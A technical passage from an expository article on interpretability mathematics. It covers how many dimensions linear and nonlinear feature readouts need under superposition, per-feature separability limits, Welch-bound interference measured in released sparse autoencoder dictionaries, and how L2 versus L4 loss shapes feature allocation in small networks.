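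Detection is easier than estimating amplitudes, but Garg and colleagues obtain a bound of the same order for it. Each readout can be scaled so that it responds to its own feature with exactly 1. The feature has to pass the threshold when it is active alone, so the threshold is below 1. If $k$ other features each contribute more than $1/k$, their sum passes the threshold even when the feature itself is absent. The rest of the proof is the same as for amplitudes.

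The number of dimensions required grows quadratically with the number of active features, $k$, but only logarithmically with the total number of features, $F$. In 4,096 dimensions, the random construction can fit almost nine million features and keep the error below 1/2 when four are active. Even with only 65,536 features, it can't guarantee that error for more than four active features.

### A million features, a hundred at a time

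Barin-Pacela and colleagues illustrate the gap with a million features, of which 100 are active at once. They put the number of dimensions needed at about 920 for nonlinear recovery and about 20,000 for linear recovery. A typical language-model activation has 4,096 dimensions, which they conclude is comfortably enough for nonlinear recovery but far too few for a linear readout.

Both figures come from the formulas above with natural logarithms and every unknown constant set to 1:

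$$100 \ln 10{,}000 \approx 921, \qquad \frac{100^2}{\ln 100}\,\ln 10{,}000 = 20{,}000.$$

They compare rates of growth, so neither is an established threshold. The constants matter a great deal. With its constants included and an allowed error of 1/2, the random construction needs 2.2 million dimensions, which is more than one per feature, so it would be simpler to give every feature its own axis. The lower bound doesn't settle the example either, because the theorem on amplitudes requires $\epsilon$ to be larger than $\sqrt5\,k^{3/2}/\sqrt F$, which is about 2.2 here, while the amplitudes are at most 1.

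A direct calculation nevertheless supports the conclusion about linear readout. With a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions and 100 active features of amplitude 1, the interference has standard deviation 0.156, and a threshold of 1/2 produces an average of almost 700 false detections per input. Avoiding all errors on 95% of inputs requires about 11,000 dimensions with that threshold, or about 8,000 with the best threshold. So 4,096 dimensions are too few even if the readout only has to work for random combinations of features, a far weaker requirement than the one behind the figure of 20,000.

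### A fixed set of active features

Vompa proves a result for this weaker demand. Choose a set of $k$ active features, then draw all the feature directions at random. Without noise, every readout is within $\epsilon$ of the true amplitude with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

$$d \ge \frac{2k}{\epsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2F}{\delta}.$$

The number of dimensions is now of order $k\log F$, so it grows in proportion to $k$ rather than $k^2$. The proof sharpens the calculation with the normal distribution. The interference on any one feature exceeds $\epsilon$ with probability at most $2e^{-d\epsilon^2/2k}$, and summing this probability over all $F$ features gives the bound.

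Vompa checked the theory in simulations with 2 to 24 active features, up to 4,096 features in total and 64 to 512 dimensions, running 40,000 trials for each combination of settings. The observed failure rate approached the rate predicted by a normal approximation as failures became rare, which is the range that matters for a reliable readout. However, the simulations used random directions, as the theorem does.

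The theorem also allows for noise in the activation. Noise and interference are independent, so their variances add, and the total must stay within the same tolerance. In the example with 65,536 features, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each readout has the same effect as about 41 extra active features. With 32 features active, this noise raises false detections from 0.0005 to about 6 per input.

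For 65,536 features in 4,096 dimensions and an error below 1/2, Vompa's bound allows 34 active features with 95% probability. The normal approximation gives a limit of 41, and Garg and colleagues' construction guarantees only four. These numbers can all be correct because the guarantee for four requires one matrix to work for every possible set of active features, while Vompa's probability applies to a set chosen before the directions are drawn. The same matrix may fail on other sets.

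There are about $10^{219}$ ways to choose 64 features out of 65,536, so a readout that fails on one set in a million still fails on about $10^{213}$ sets. Anyone who knows the feature directions can easily find a failing set by picking a feature, ranking the others by their overlap with it, and activating only those at the top of the list. In the random example, the top nine overlaps add up to about 0.55, which is enough to falsely detect the chosen feature. The top 32 add up to about 1.8, so the readout for this absent feature is higher than it usually is for an active one.

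The signs of the overlaps also explain the two growth rates. Overlaps selected to have the same sign add up in proportion to $k$, so the interference is of order $k/\sqrt d$, and the number of dimensions $d$ must grow in proportion to $k^2$ to keep it small. If the signs are random, the overlaps mostly cancel and the interference is of order $\sqrt{k/d}$, so it is enough for $d$ to grow in proportion to $k$. The logarithms appear because the interference must be small in all $F$ readouts at once.

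It is an open question which case is closer to a language model. Text activates features in related groups, and related features may have similar directions, like "December" and "Christmas" in the networks of Prieto and colleagues. The overlaps among features that are active together could then mostly have the same sign, which would make a calculation with random sets too optimistic. But most of the $10^{219}$ sets never occur in any text, so a guarantee for all of them is much stronger than a model needs. Vompa acknowledges that the connection to language models is speculative.

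Borobia and colleagues also point out that the probability in theorems of this kind covers the draw of the feature matrix, but a trained network has one particular matrix. For random matrices this is manageable, because if a random matrix and a random set fail together once in 10,000 draws, at least 99% of matrices fail on at most 1% of sets. But training doesn't draw a matrix at random, so we can't conclude from the theorem that the trained matrix is likely to be among that 99%.

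### The separability limit of one feature

Borobia and colleagues show how to answer the worst-case question exactly for a particular matrix. For each feature, they compute the number of active features at which affine detection becomes impossible. This number is the feature's *separability limit*, $\kappa_i$, which they call the collision frontier.

Suppose every feature is either off (0) or on (1), with at most $k$ features on at once. The possible activations then split into those where feature $i$ is on and those where it is off. An affine rule detects the feature if it puts these two sets on opposite sides of a flat boundary. If the rule's readout is above the threshold at several points, it is also above the threshold at any weighted average of them, and the same holds below the threshold. The set of all weighted averages of a set's points is its *convex hull*, so an affine rule exists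 exactly when the two convex hulls do not intersect.

Averaging codes of zeros and ones produces codes with fractional amplitudes. It can produce every code whose amplitudes are between 0 and 1 and add up to at most the number of features allowed. A point that belongs to both hulls therefore satisfies

$$\varphi_i + \sum_{j\ne i} u_j\varphi_j = \sum_{j \ne i} v_j\varphi_j,$$

where all $u_j$ and $v_j$ are between 0 and 1. On the left, feature $i$ uses up one of the $k$ places, so the $u_j$ add up to at most $k-1$. On the right, the $v_j$ add up to at most $k$.

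If a feature appears on both sides, subtracting the smaller amount from both keeps the equation true and lowers both totals. Only the differences $z_j = v_j - u_j$ matter, and the equation becomes $\varphi_i = \sum_{j\neq i} z_j\varphi_j$. The hulls meet when the other directions can reproduce $\varphi_i$ within the limits on the totals. Write $z_j^+$ for the positive part of $z_j$ and $z_j^-$ for the size of its negative part. The smallest $k$ at which this can happen is given by

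$$\kappa_i = \min_z\; \max\Big(\sum_j z_j^+,\; 1 + \sum_j z_j^-\Big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{j\ne i} z_j\varphi_j = \varphi_i,\;\; |z_j| \le 1.$$

An affine rule can detect feature $i$ with up to $k$ features active if and only if $\kappa_i > k$. A limit of 7.4 means detection works with up to seven active features but fails with eight. If no $z$ meets the conditions, the limit is infinite.

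This is a *linear programme*, the minimisation of a linear quantity under linear constraints, and standard software solves it exactly. We put it in that form by splitting $z$ into $v - u$, with both parts nonnegative, and minimising a number $t$ that is at least $\sum_j v_j$ and at least $1+\sum_j u_j$. One solution covers every value of $k$. But the computing time grows steeply with size. Borobia and colleagues needed about a third of a second per feature in 200 dimensions, and computed $\kappa$ only for small networks, not for the released autoencoders.

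A case with three features in two dimensions is small enough to solve by hand:

$$\varphi_1 = (1, 0), \quad \varphi_2 = (0.6, 0.8), \quad \varphi_3 = (0.6, -0.8).$$

Reproducing $\varphi_1$ requires $z_2 = z_3$ in the second coordinate and $1.2\,z_2 = 1$ in the first, so $z_2 = z_3 = 5/6$ and $\kappa_1 = \max(5/3, 1) = 5/3$. Feature 1 is detectable when one feature is active at a time, but not when two can be active at once.

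When only one feature is active at a time, the rule "first coordinate above 0.8" detects feature 1, and it still works if the activation is disturbed by less than 0.2. When two features can be active together, no affine rule detects feature 1. Features 2 and 3 together produce $(1.2, 0)$, and having no active features produces $(0, 0)$. Feature 1 alone produces $(1, 0)$, which lies on the line between those two points, and an affine rule can't accept a point between two points it rejects. A nonlinear rule can still detect feature 1 because all the activations are different.

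Those three inputs are enough to prove the failure, and anyone can check the proof without rerunning the solver. Borobia and colleagues point out that such a list exists whenever a feature isn't separable, and that it never needs more than $d+2$ inputs.

Feature 2 in the same matrix has no limit. Reproducing its direction would take $z_3 = -1$ and $z_1 = 1.2$, but 1.2 is not allowed. The rule $x_1 + x_2 > 1.1$ detects feature 2 correctly in all eight combinations of the three features. So features that share a matrix can have very different limits, and a single limit given for the whole matrix is usually the worst of them.

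For three directions 120 degrees apart, the only combination of the other two that equals $\varphi_1$ is $-\varphi_2 - \varphi_3$, so $\kappa_1 = 3$. Detection works with two active features but fails with three, because the three directions cancel out.

The programme also provides a check on the quadratic bound. If the required number of dimensions, $d$, grows like $k^2$, the worst feature's limit should grow roughly like the square root of $d$. In random matrices with twice as many features as dimensions, Borobia and colleagues found that the smallest $\kappa$ rose from 3.2 in 50 dimensions to 8.9 in 400. This is an increase by a factor of about 2.8, which matches the square root of the eightfold increase in dimensions. In trained networks, the limit depends heavily on the loss.

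### Weak features

The programme assumes that every active feature has amplitude 1. If amplitudes vary, the programme needs a minimum active amplitude $\alpha$, below which a feature counts as absent. Without this minimum, the two hulls touch for every matrix, and no feature is separable.

If active amplitudes lie between $\alpha$ and 1, the hardest case for detection is feature $i$ at amplitude $\alpha$. The other directions then have to reproduce only $\alpha\varphi_i$. Dividing the equation by $\alpha$ gives

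$$\kappa_i(\alpha) = \min_z\; \max\Big(\alpha\sum_j z_j^+,\; 1 + \alpha\sum_j z_j^-\Big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{j\ne i} z_j\varphi_j = \varphi_i,\;\; |z_j| \le 1/\alpha.$$

In the example with three features in a plane, $z_2$ and $z_3$ are still 5/6. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the limit for feature 1 falls from 5/3 to 1, so an affine rule can't reliably detect feature 1 even when only one feature is active at a time. Feature 1 alone at amplitude 0.5 produces $(0.5, 0)$, which is halfway between the activations that features 2 and 3 each produce alone at amplitude 5/6. The readout works with one active feature only if $\alpha$ is above 0.6.

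The amplitudes affect $\kappa$ only through their minimum, because a rule that must work in every case has to handle the weakest one. In average squared error, by contrast, common amplitudes count for more than rare ones. Anyone who reports a separability limit for graded features must therefore state the minimum amplitude that counts as active, and for a language model this threshold is partly a matter of choice.

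### A ceiling for every matrix

Some limits hold for any arrangement of directions. Borobia and colleagues derive one from the fact that any $d+2$ vectors in $d$ dimensions are *affinely dependent*, which means that there are coefficients $l_j$, not all zero, with

$$\sum_j l_j\varphi_j = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_j l_j = 0.$$

Let $i$ be the feature with the largest coefficient in absolute value. Solving for its direction gives $\varphi_i = \sum_j z_j\varphi_j$ with $z_j = -l_j/l_i$. The coefficients $z_j$ have absolute value at most 1, they sum to 1, and at most $d+1$ of them are nonzero. Because they sum to 1, the two totals in the programme, $\sum_j z_j^+$ and $1 + \sum_j z_j^-$, are equal. The absolute values of the coefficients sum to at most $d+1$, so each total is at most $d/2 + 1$.

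If there are at least $d+2$ features in $d$ dimensions, some feature has a separability limit of at most $d/2+1$. So in 4,096 dimensions, no matrix allows affine detection of every feature when more than 2,048 are active.

That ceiling is generous, and a second theorem in the same paper gives a much lower one when there are many more features than dimensions. It uses the leverage $h_i$. Of all the ways to reproduce $\varphi_i$ from the other directions, the one with the smallest coefficients has squared length $h_i/(1-h_i)$. The absolute values of $F-1$ numbers add up to at most $\sqrt{F-1}$ times the length of the list, so any feature whose leverage is at most one half satisfies

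$$(\kappa_i - 1)^2 \;\le\; \frac{h_i}{1-h_i}\,(F-1).$$

The average leverage is $d/F$, so at least one feature has a leverage no higher than that. With 65,536 features in 4,096 dimensions, the average is 1/16, and the formula gives a limit of about 67 features active together. If 68 can be active together, there is at least one feature that no affine rule can read, however the directions are arranged. When $F$ is much larger than $d$, the limit is close to $1+\sqrt d$, which is again consistent with the required number of dimensions growing with the square of $k$.

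This ceiling applies to the worst feature in its worst combination, and most features on most inputs may still be readable when many more features are active. The true limit for the worst feature can be far lower than the ceiling. In one small trained network, the formula predicts failure at 11 active features, but the exact limit is between 4 and 5.

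## The least interference a set of feature directions allows

A separability limit describes one feature in its worst combination, and finding it requires solving a linear programme for each feature. The average squared interference between features takes far less computation. Its lowest possible value depends only on the number of features and the number of dimensions, so we can measure how close a trained dictionary comes to it.

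### A floor from rank and trace

Take again the matrix $M = R\Phi$, whose entry $M_{ij}$ is the response of feature $i$'s readout to feature $j$. Scale each probe vector so that it responds to its own feature with exactly 1. The diagonal of $M$ then consists of ones, and every other entry is interference. The average of the squared off-diagonal entries can't be arbitrarily small, for the following reasons:

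1. The rank of $M$ is at most $d$, so it has at most $d$ nonzero singular values.
2. The trace of $M$ is $F$, because each of its $F$ diagonal entries is 1. The trace of a matrix is never larger than the sum of its singular values, so the singular values sum to at least $F$.
3. If $d$ numbers have a fixed sum, the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal. The squared singular values therefore sum to at least $d\,(F/d)^2 = F^2/d$.
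4. The squared singular values have the same sum as the squared entries of $M$. The diagonal contributes $F$ to that sum, which leaves at least $F^2/d - F = F(F-d)/d$ for the interference.

There are $F(F-1)$ off-diagonal entries, so their mean square is at least

$$W = \frac{F-d}{d(F-1)}.$$

Lloyd Welch proved a version of this bound in 1974 for designing communication signals. *Geometry of the Welch Bounds* (Datta, Howard and Cochran, 2009) gives the rank-and-trace proof for the overlaps within a set of unit vectors. Borobia and colleagues apply the argument to any linear readout, including one whose probe vectors differ from the feature directions.

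For 65,536 features in 4,096 dimensions, $W$ is 0.000229, so the typical size of a single overlap is at least 0.0151. Two random directions have a typical overlap of $1/64$, or 0.0156, which is 3% larger. With random sets of 50 active features, the root-mean-square interference, averaged over all features, is at least 0.107 for any directions and any readout scaled in this way, and about 0.110 for random directions read by projection. Choosing the directions more carefully would therefore reduce the mean-square interference by almost nothing.

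The largest overlap can't be smaller than the root-mean-square overlap, so it is at least $\sqrt W$, which is roughly $1/\sqrt d$ when $F$ is much larger than $d$. Shi and colleagues point out that a guarantee based on the largest overlap, like the one for the random construction, therefore needs on the order of $k^2/\epsilon^2$ dimensions even with the best arrangement of unit directions.

### Three directions in a plane

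Three unit vectors 120 degrees apart reach the lower bound. With $F = 3$ and $d = 2$, the formula gives $W = 1/4$. Each pair of vectors has an overlap of $-1/2$, which squares to $1/4$.

The same vectors show why the scaling matters. Borobia and colleagues multiply the first probe vector by 1/10 and the other two by 1/20. The largest response to a wrong feature falls from 1/2 to 1/20, which appears far below the floor, but the responses to the right features also fall, to 1/10 for the first and 1/20 for the other two. Scaling each of these responses back to 1 restores interference of 1/2. The floor limits interference relative to the signal, because shrinking the probe vectors reduces both.

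Unless the scale is fixed, gradient descent can lower interference by shrinking the readouts. When Borobia and colleagues optimised directions and readouts for low interference without fixing the scale, the readouts shrank towards zero in all 36 runs. In 25 of those runs, at least one feature's own response became too small to rescale. With the scale fixed, 60 runs ended an average of 0.06% above the floor.

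This floor differs from the earlier bound on squared error, $\sigma^2(F-d)$, because that bound allows a readout to shrink its response to the feature. For uncorrelated features of equal variance whose directions meet the floor, Shi and colleagues calculate that projecting onto each feature's own direction gives $F/d$ times the squared error of the best shrunken readout. With 65,536 features in 4,096 dimensions, that is a factor of 16.

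### The best readout for given directions

The floor applies to the best possible arrangement of directions. A particular feature matrix usually has a higher minimum, which we can calculate one feature at a time.

For feature $i$, we look for the probe vector $r$ that satisfies $r^\top\varphi_i = 1$ and has the smallest summed squared response to the other features. That sum is

$$\sum_{j\neq i}(r^\top\varphi_j)^2 = r^\top\Phi\Phi^\top r - 1.$$

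At the minimum, the gradient of $r^\top\Phi\Phi^\top r$ must be a multiple of $\varphi_i$, so $r$ must be a multiple of $(\Phi\Phi^\top)^{-1}\varphi_i$. The condition $r^\top\varphi_i = 1$ fixes the multiple:

$$r_i = \frac{(\Phi\Phi^\top)^{-1}\varphi_i}{h_i}, \qquad h_i = \varphi_i^\top(\Phi\Phi^\top)^{-1}\varphi_i.$$

The denominator $h_i$ is the feature's leverage. Substituting $r_i$ into the sum of squared responses to other features gives a minimum of $1/h_i - 1$. A feature with leverage 1 can therefore be free of interference. The minimum is 15 at a leverage of 1/16 and 31 at 1/32.

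Halving a feature's leverage can greatly increase false detections. Suppose again that 50 of 65,536 features are active. With the best readout, a feature of leverage 1/16 has typical interference of 0.107, and a feature of leverage 1/32 has 0.154. If the interference is normally distributed and the threshold is 1/2, the feature with lower leverage produces false detections about 400 times as often.

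The leverages always sum to $d$, so raising one feature's leverage lowers that of others. If the leverages start out equal, this reduces the first feature's minimum interference by less than it increases the others'. For example, two features with leverage 1/16 each have minimum interferences that sum to 30. Changing their leverages to 1/32 and 3/32 keeps the total leverage the same but raises that sum to 40.7.

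Averaged over all pairs, the lowest mean squared interference that $\Phi$ allows is

$$W_*(\Phi) = \frac{\sum_i 1/h_i - F}{F(F-1)}.$$

To compare it with the floor, write $c = d/F$ for the average leverage and expand the square in

$$\sum_i \frac{(h_i - c)^2}{c^2h_i} = \frac{\sum_i h_i}{c^2} - \frac{2F}{c} + \sum_i\frac1{h_i} = \sum_i \frac1{h_i} - \frac{F^2}{d}.$$

The last step uses $\sum_i h_i = d$. Since the floor corresponds to $\sum_i 1/h_i = F^2/d$, the ratio of the two minimums is

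$$R_{\text{geom}} = \frac{W_*(\Phi)}{W} = 1 + \frac{d}{F(F-d)}\sum_i\frac{(h_i-c)^2}{c^2h_i}.$$

The excess over the floor is zero when every feature has leverage $d/F$. Otherwise, it depends only on how unevenly leverage is spread. Features with low leverage get the most weight because $h_i$ appears in the denominator.

### Separating the directions from the readout

A network or an autoencoder may not use the best readout for its directions. Borobia and colleagues therefore split the distance from the floor into two factors. If $W(R,\Phi)$ is the mean squared interference of the readout in use, then

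$$\frac{W(R,\Phi)}{W} = \underbrace{\frac{W_*(\Phi)}{W}}_{R_{\text{geom}}}\times\underbrace{\frac{W(R,\Phi)}{W_*(\Phi)}}_{R_{\text{readout}}}.$$

$R_{\text{geom}}$ describes the directions, and $R_{\text{readout}}$ describes how far the readout is from the best one for those directions. Neither can be below 1.

The directions $(1, 0)$, $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.6, -0.8)$ give a small example. Their leverages are 0.581, 0.709 and 0.709, which sum to 2, and $R_{\text{geom}}$ is 1.026. If we read each feature by projecting onto its own direction, the mean squared interference is 1.065 times the floor, so $R_{\text{readout}}$ is 1.037. For the second feature, the projection responds to the other two features with 0.6 and −0.28. With the best readout, these responses are 0.49 and −0.41, and their sum of squares falls from 0.438 to 0.410.

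For random directions, nearly all of the interference above the floor comes from using projection as the readout. Borobia and colleagues put 2,048 random directions in 128 dimensions and found interference 6.6% above the floor with projection and 0.1% above with the best readout. With twice as many features as dimensions, interference with projection was about double the floor.

If a paper computes the ratio with the best readout, $R_{\text{readout}}$ is 1 by construction, so the ratio contains no information about the decoder the network itself uses.

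### Reaching the floor without learning anything

The mean squared overlap is a natural summary of a dictionary. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026), for example, defines it as the dictionary's mean self-coherence and gives the Welch bounds as its lower limit. A value near the limit does not necessarily mean that training has found an efficient arrangement.

Results from random matrices undermine that reading. Borobia and colleagues generated seven random matrices with the same shapes as the trained ones they studied, and $R_{\text{geom}}$ was between 1.0000 and 1.0005. In a large random matrix, every feature is separated from the rest by about the same amount, so the leverages are almost equal. In the seven matrices, their standard deviation was 0.5% to 2% of their mean.

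Equal leverage doesn't even guarantee that features are distinguishable. The earlier example of 16 copies of the same 4,096 perpendicular directions also reaches the floor exactly. Each feature has an overlap of 1 with its 15 duplicates and 0 with all other features, so the mean squared interference is $15/65{,}535$. The mean square is almost the same in a random matrix of the same size, where each feature overlaps slightly with nearly all of the 65,535 others.

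Higher powers of the overlaps do separate the two matrices. The sum of the fourth powers is about 1,300 times as large for the duplicated directions as for the random ones. Datta and colleagues extend the rank argument to fourth and higher even powers, but the lower bound for fourth powers is useful only when $F$ exceeds $d(d+1)/2$, which is about 8.4 million features in 4,096 dimensions.

A ratio slightly above 1 does not guarantee that every feature can be read linearly either. In the example with $R_{\text{geom}} = 1.026$, no affine rule can detect the first feature when two features may be active together.

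The ratio also can't show whether a dictionary has found the right directions. Rotating every column the same way leaves all the leverages unchanged, although the rotated columns may match none of the network's features. Conversely, a sparse autoencoder may fail to find true features whose interference is almost exactly at the floor. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) generated activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. When all features were equally frequent, TopK autoencoders recovered 99.9% of the directions. Three other types recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance of the activations.

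### Forty released matrices

Borobia and colleagues computed $R_{\text{geom}}$ for 40 released matrices. Of these, 24 are decoders of sparse autoencoders for Qwen, Pythia and SmolLM2 language models. The other 16 are the final projections of the MLP layers in LFM2.5-350M, a language model that combines convolution and attention. Each column of these projections is the vector that one neuron adds to the layer's output. The columns were not trained as a dictionary, so including them tests whether the pattern extends beyond autoencoders.

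The calculation needs only the matrix. It takes seconds and involves no activations, but it also gives no information about what the latents respond to. The researchers scaled every column to length one and compared each matrix with a random matrix of the same shape. All 40 were further above the floor than their controls, with $R_{\text{geom}}$ from 1.0055 to 1.2018. The excess for the autoencoders was as follows:

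| Autoencoders trained on | Dimensions | Latents | Excess over the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 3 layers | 4,096 | 65,536 | 1.8–20.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 4 layers | 2,048 | 32,768 | 0.6–18.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B, 4 layers | 2,048 | 32,768 | 3.1–17.0% |
| Pythia-160m, 3 dictionary sizes | 768 | 4,084–65,536 | 6.7–7.5% |
| SmolLM2-135M, 10 layers | 576 | 36,864 | 1.1–13.5% |
| SmolLM2-135M with random weights, 10 layers | 576 | 36,864 | 0.4–0.7% |

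The last row is a separate control and not part of the 40.

So the trained dictionaries allow slightly worse linear readout than random directions do, at least by this measure. The excess is small on average. Even at the highest ratio, 20% more squared interference means only about 10% more interference in typical size. But the interference is uneven across latents, since the excess exists only because some latents have less leverage than others. In the trained matrices, the standard deviation of leverage was 9% to 47% of the mean.

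By the earlier bound on the separability limit $\kappa$, the lowest leverage in each matrix limits how many features can be active before affine detection fails for some feature. In the 40 trained matrices, failure is guaranteed at 13 to 45 active features, 4 to 40 fewer than in the matched random matrices. The published autoencoders typically have 50 or 64 active latents, so each dictionary has at least one latent that no single affine rule can detect across all combinations of that size. The same is true of most of the matched random matrices.

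Borobia and colleagues' theorem proves failure above the ceiling but not success below it, so it doesn't support their description of a random matrix as "still safe" at sparsities where a trained one already fails. The comparison shows that guaranteed failure begins earlier for trained matrices, but not how far apart the true limits of trained and random matrices are.

### Trained models against random ones

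The fitting procedure might spread leverage unevenly, whatever the activations look like. Comparison with a random matrix can't rule this out, because a random matrix isn't fitted. EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, had released autoencoders that provide a better control. They were trained with the same recipe and data on SmolLM2-135M and on a copy of the model with random weights.

In all ten layers, the autoencoder for the random model was closer to the floor than the one for the trained model. In layer 18, the excess was 13.5% for the trained model and 0.6% for the random one. Borobia and colleagues conclude that the excess reflects what the model represents and not the act of fitting an autoencoder. That is right for most of the excess in most layers, but fitting also contributes, since the autoencoders for the random model were 0.4% to 0.7% above the floor and the random matrix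 of this shape was only 0.01% above it. In layer 3, the excess was only 1.05% for the trained model, compared with 0.45% for the random one.

The experiment also covers only one pair of models. Training changes many properties of activations at once, including their variance in different directions and how often they point the same way. We can't tell from the comparison which of these changes makes leverage uneven, or whether the uneven part corresponds to meaningful features.

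Comparing trained models with randomly initialised ones is useful because some popular measures fail to distinguish the two. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that latents from random transformers can look about as interpretable as latents from trained ones. One proposed explanation is that text is sparse, so simple latents can arise from the input without any learned computation. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) instead compared the relations among latents and found very low similarity between autoencoders for Pythia-70m and those for a randomised copy.

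*SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, found clearer differences on Pythia-1B. Autoencoders for the trained model scored much better on most supervised tests, including one of whether a few latents can predict a known property. But autoencoders for the random model scored higher on targeted probe perturbation. The benchmark's metrics were meant for comparing autoencoders on the same model, so differences between models are harder to interpret. $R_{\text{geom}}$ does differ between the two SmolLM2 models in every layer, but the random model scores better, which is the opposite of what one would expect from a quality score.

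### Depth and width

The excess varied much more with layer than with dictionary size. In Qwen3-8B, it was 8.1% at layer 4, 20.2% at layer 17 and 1.8% at layer 30. In the other two Qwen models, it was also highest at intermediate layers and lowest at the deepest layer sampled.

This was not a general rule. In SmolLM2, the excess was lowest at layer 3, peaked at layer 18 and fell to 2.5% by layer 21. In LFM2.5, it was lowest at the second-to-last layer. A single layer's ratio is therefore weak evidence about the rest of a model.

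To isolate the effect of width, Borobia and colleagues compared three Pythia-160m autoencoders trained on the same layer with 64 active latents. $R_{\text{geom}}$ barely changed across widths of 4,084, 32,768 and 65,536 latents (1.067, 1.075 and 1.073), but the spread of leverage rose from 28% to 40% to 47% of the mean.

These results are compatible because the standard deviation is sensitive to a few latents with unusually high leverage, whereas the sum of $1/h_i$ depends mainly on latents with low leverage. In the wider dictionaries, most of the additional spread was among high-leverage latents, where it has little effect on interference.

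A wider dictionary can be harder to read even if the ratio is stable. With the same number of active latents, each readout has about the same amount of interference, but more inactive latents could produce a false detection.

### What the ratio leaves out

Leverage depends on the lengths of the columns as well as their directions. Shrinking a column makes its feature harder to read and lowers its leverage. Borobia and colleagues note that shrinking a few columns in a random matrix can raise its ratio by more than the excess of any dictionary they measured. Scaling every column to length one avoids this but treats all latents as equally strong.

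The ratio also gives equal weight to every pair of features, including pairs that never occur on the same input and so can overlap without interfering. Borobia and colleagues prove that the expected squared interference on real inputs depends on how strong each feature tends to be and which features are active together. A model might also benefit from giving common features more leverage and rare ones less. Uneven leverage could then be a sensible use of limited dimensions, even though it raises $R_{\text{geom}}$.

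Some latents in a trained autoencoder never activate, but their decoder columns still affect the leverage of all the others. Two autoencoders that compute the same function can therefore have different ratios. The widest dictionaries are the most likely to contain such columns, which makes the Pythia comparison less certain. Identifying these columns so they can be removed would require activation data.

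There is also no direct evidence that a lower ratio makes a dictionary more useful. Borobia and colleagues did not compare their measurements with reconstruction quality, steering or any other practical result. Korznikov and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B with 73,728 latents. They separately tried fixing the decoder columns at random values, keeping the columns close to their random starting directions, and fixing the encoder at random values. A decoder fixed at directions drawn uniformly at random from the sphere has almost equal leverages, so it stays near the floor throughout training.

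The restricted autoencoders came close to fully trained ones on several tests. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for predicting known properties from a few latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour. If even leverage were a large practical advantage, a fixed random decoder might be expected to clearly beat a trained one on at least one test, and its 0.01 lead in editing is too small to count. But Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these tests are too weak to show whether an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. Tests that hardly distinguish learned directions from random ones are also unlikely to detect the effect of a 10% or 20% difference in interference.

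## Squared and fourth-power error in small trained networks

Small networks trained on synthetic features can show how the loss affects linear readability, because an experimenter can train the same network twice, change only the exponent of the loss, and check both results against the true features. Released dictionaries can't show this, because nearly all of them were trained with squared error.

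### What the exponent rewards

An error of 1 on one output adds as much to the L2 loss as errors of 0.1 on each of 100 outputs, but it adds 100 times as much to the L4 loss.

Gradient descent follows the slope of the loss, and the contrast in slopes is also large. The derivative of $e^2$ is $2e$ and the derivative of $e^4$ is $4e^3$. A small reduction in the error of 1 therefore lowers the loss more than an equal reduction in one of the errors of 0.1, by a factor of 10 under L2 and 1,000 under L4.

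A network with too few neurons can have either pattern of errors. In a simple example, a network has a single ReLU neuron for two features, $b_1$ and $b_2$, only one of which is active at a time. The network should output $\text{ReLU}(b_1)$ and $\text{ReLU}(b_2)$. The neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(w_1b_1 + w_2b_2)$, where the weights are nonnegative and $w_1^2 + w_2^2 = 1$. The network's two outputs are $w_1$ and $w_2$ times this value.

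If feature 1 is active with amplitude 1, the outputs are $w_1^2$ and $w_1w_2$, but they should be 1 and 0. The squared errors sum to

$$(1-w_1^2)^2 + w_1^2w_2^2 = w_2^2.$$

By the same calculation, the squared errors for feature 2 sum to $w_1^2$. The total for the two features is 1 whatever the weights are, but the L4 total depends on them:

| Weights | L2 loss (feature 1 + feature 2) | L4 loss (feature 1 + feature 2) |
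|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.36 + 0.64 = 1 | 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29 |
| 0.71 and 0.71 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.125 + 0.125 = 0.25 |

So L2 is the same whether the neuron serves one feature perfectly or both features badly. L4 is lowest when it serves them equally.

With 100 features and 50 neurons, if 50 features get a neuron each and the other 50 get none, the loss for one active feature of amplitude 1 is 0 for half the features and 1 for the other half. The average loss is therefore 1/2 for any exponent.

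Alternatively, suppose the network treats all 100 features alike, so that an active feature's own output is $a$ instead of 1. With one positive feature active and no biases, the ReLU network acts as a matrix of rank at most 50. The floor on interference therefore applies. It says that the mean squared interference on the other 99 outputs is at least $a^2/99$. If the interference reaches the floor and spreads evenly, each of those outputs is off by $a/\sqrt{99}$, or about $0.1a$. With exponent $q$, the loss for one active feature is

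$$(1-a)^q + 99\left(\frac{a}{\sqrt{99}}\right)^q.$$

For $q=2$, the loss under equal treatment is $(1-a)^2 + a^2$, which has a minimum of 1/2 at $a = 1/2$. The network that leaves out half the features has the same loss. For $q=4$, the loss under equal treatment is $(1-a)^4 + a^4/99$, which has a minimum of about 0.0056 at $a = 0.82$. This is about 90 times lower than the loss from leaving out half the features. Equal treatment has the lower loss for every exponent above 2, since setting $a = 1/2$ already gives a loss below 1/2.

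The rank bound also implies that no 50-neuron network of this kind can have an average L2 loss below 1/2 on inputs with one active feature. Many arrangements reach that value. The one a network learns must depend on inputs with several active features and on the course of training, and this calculation doesn't predict it.

This is compatible with the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, which learned superposition under squared error. Those models apply a ReLU to their outputs, which removes much of the interference. In the networks here, the ReLU comes earlier and the last step is linear, so the interference stays in the output.

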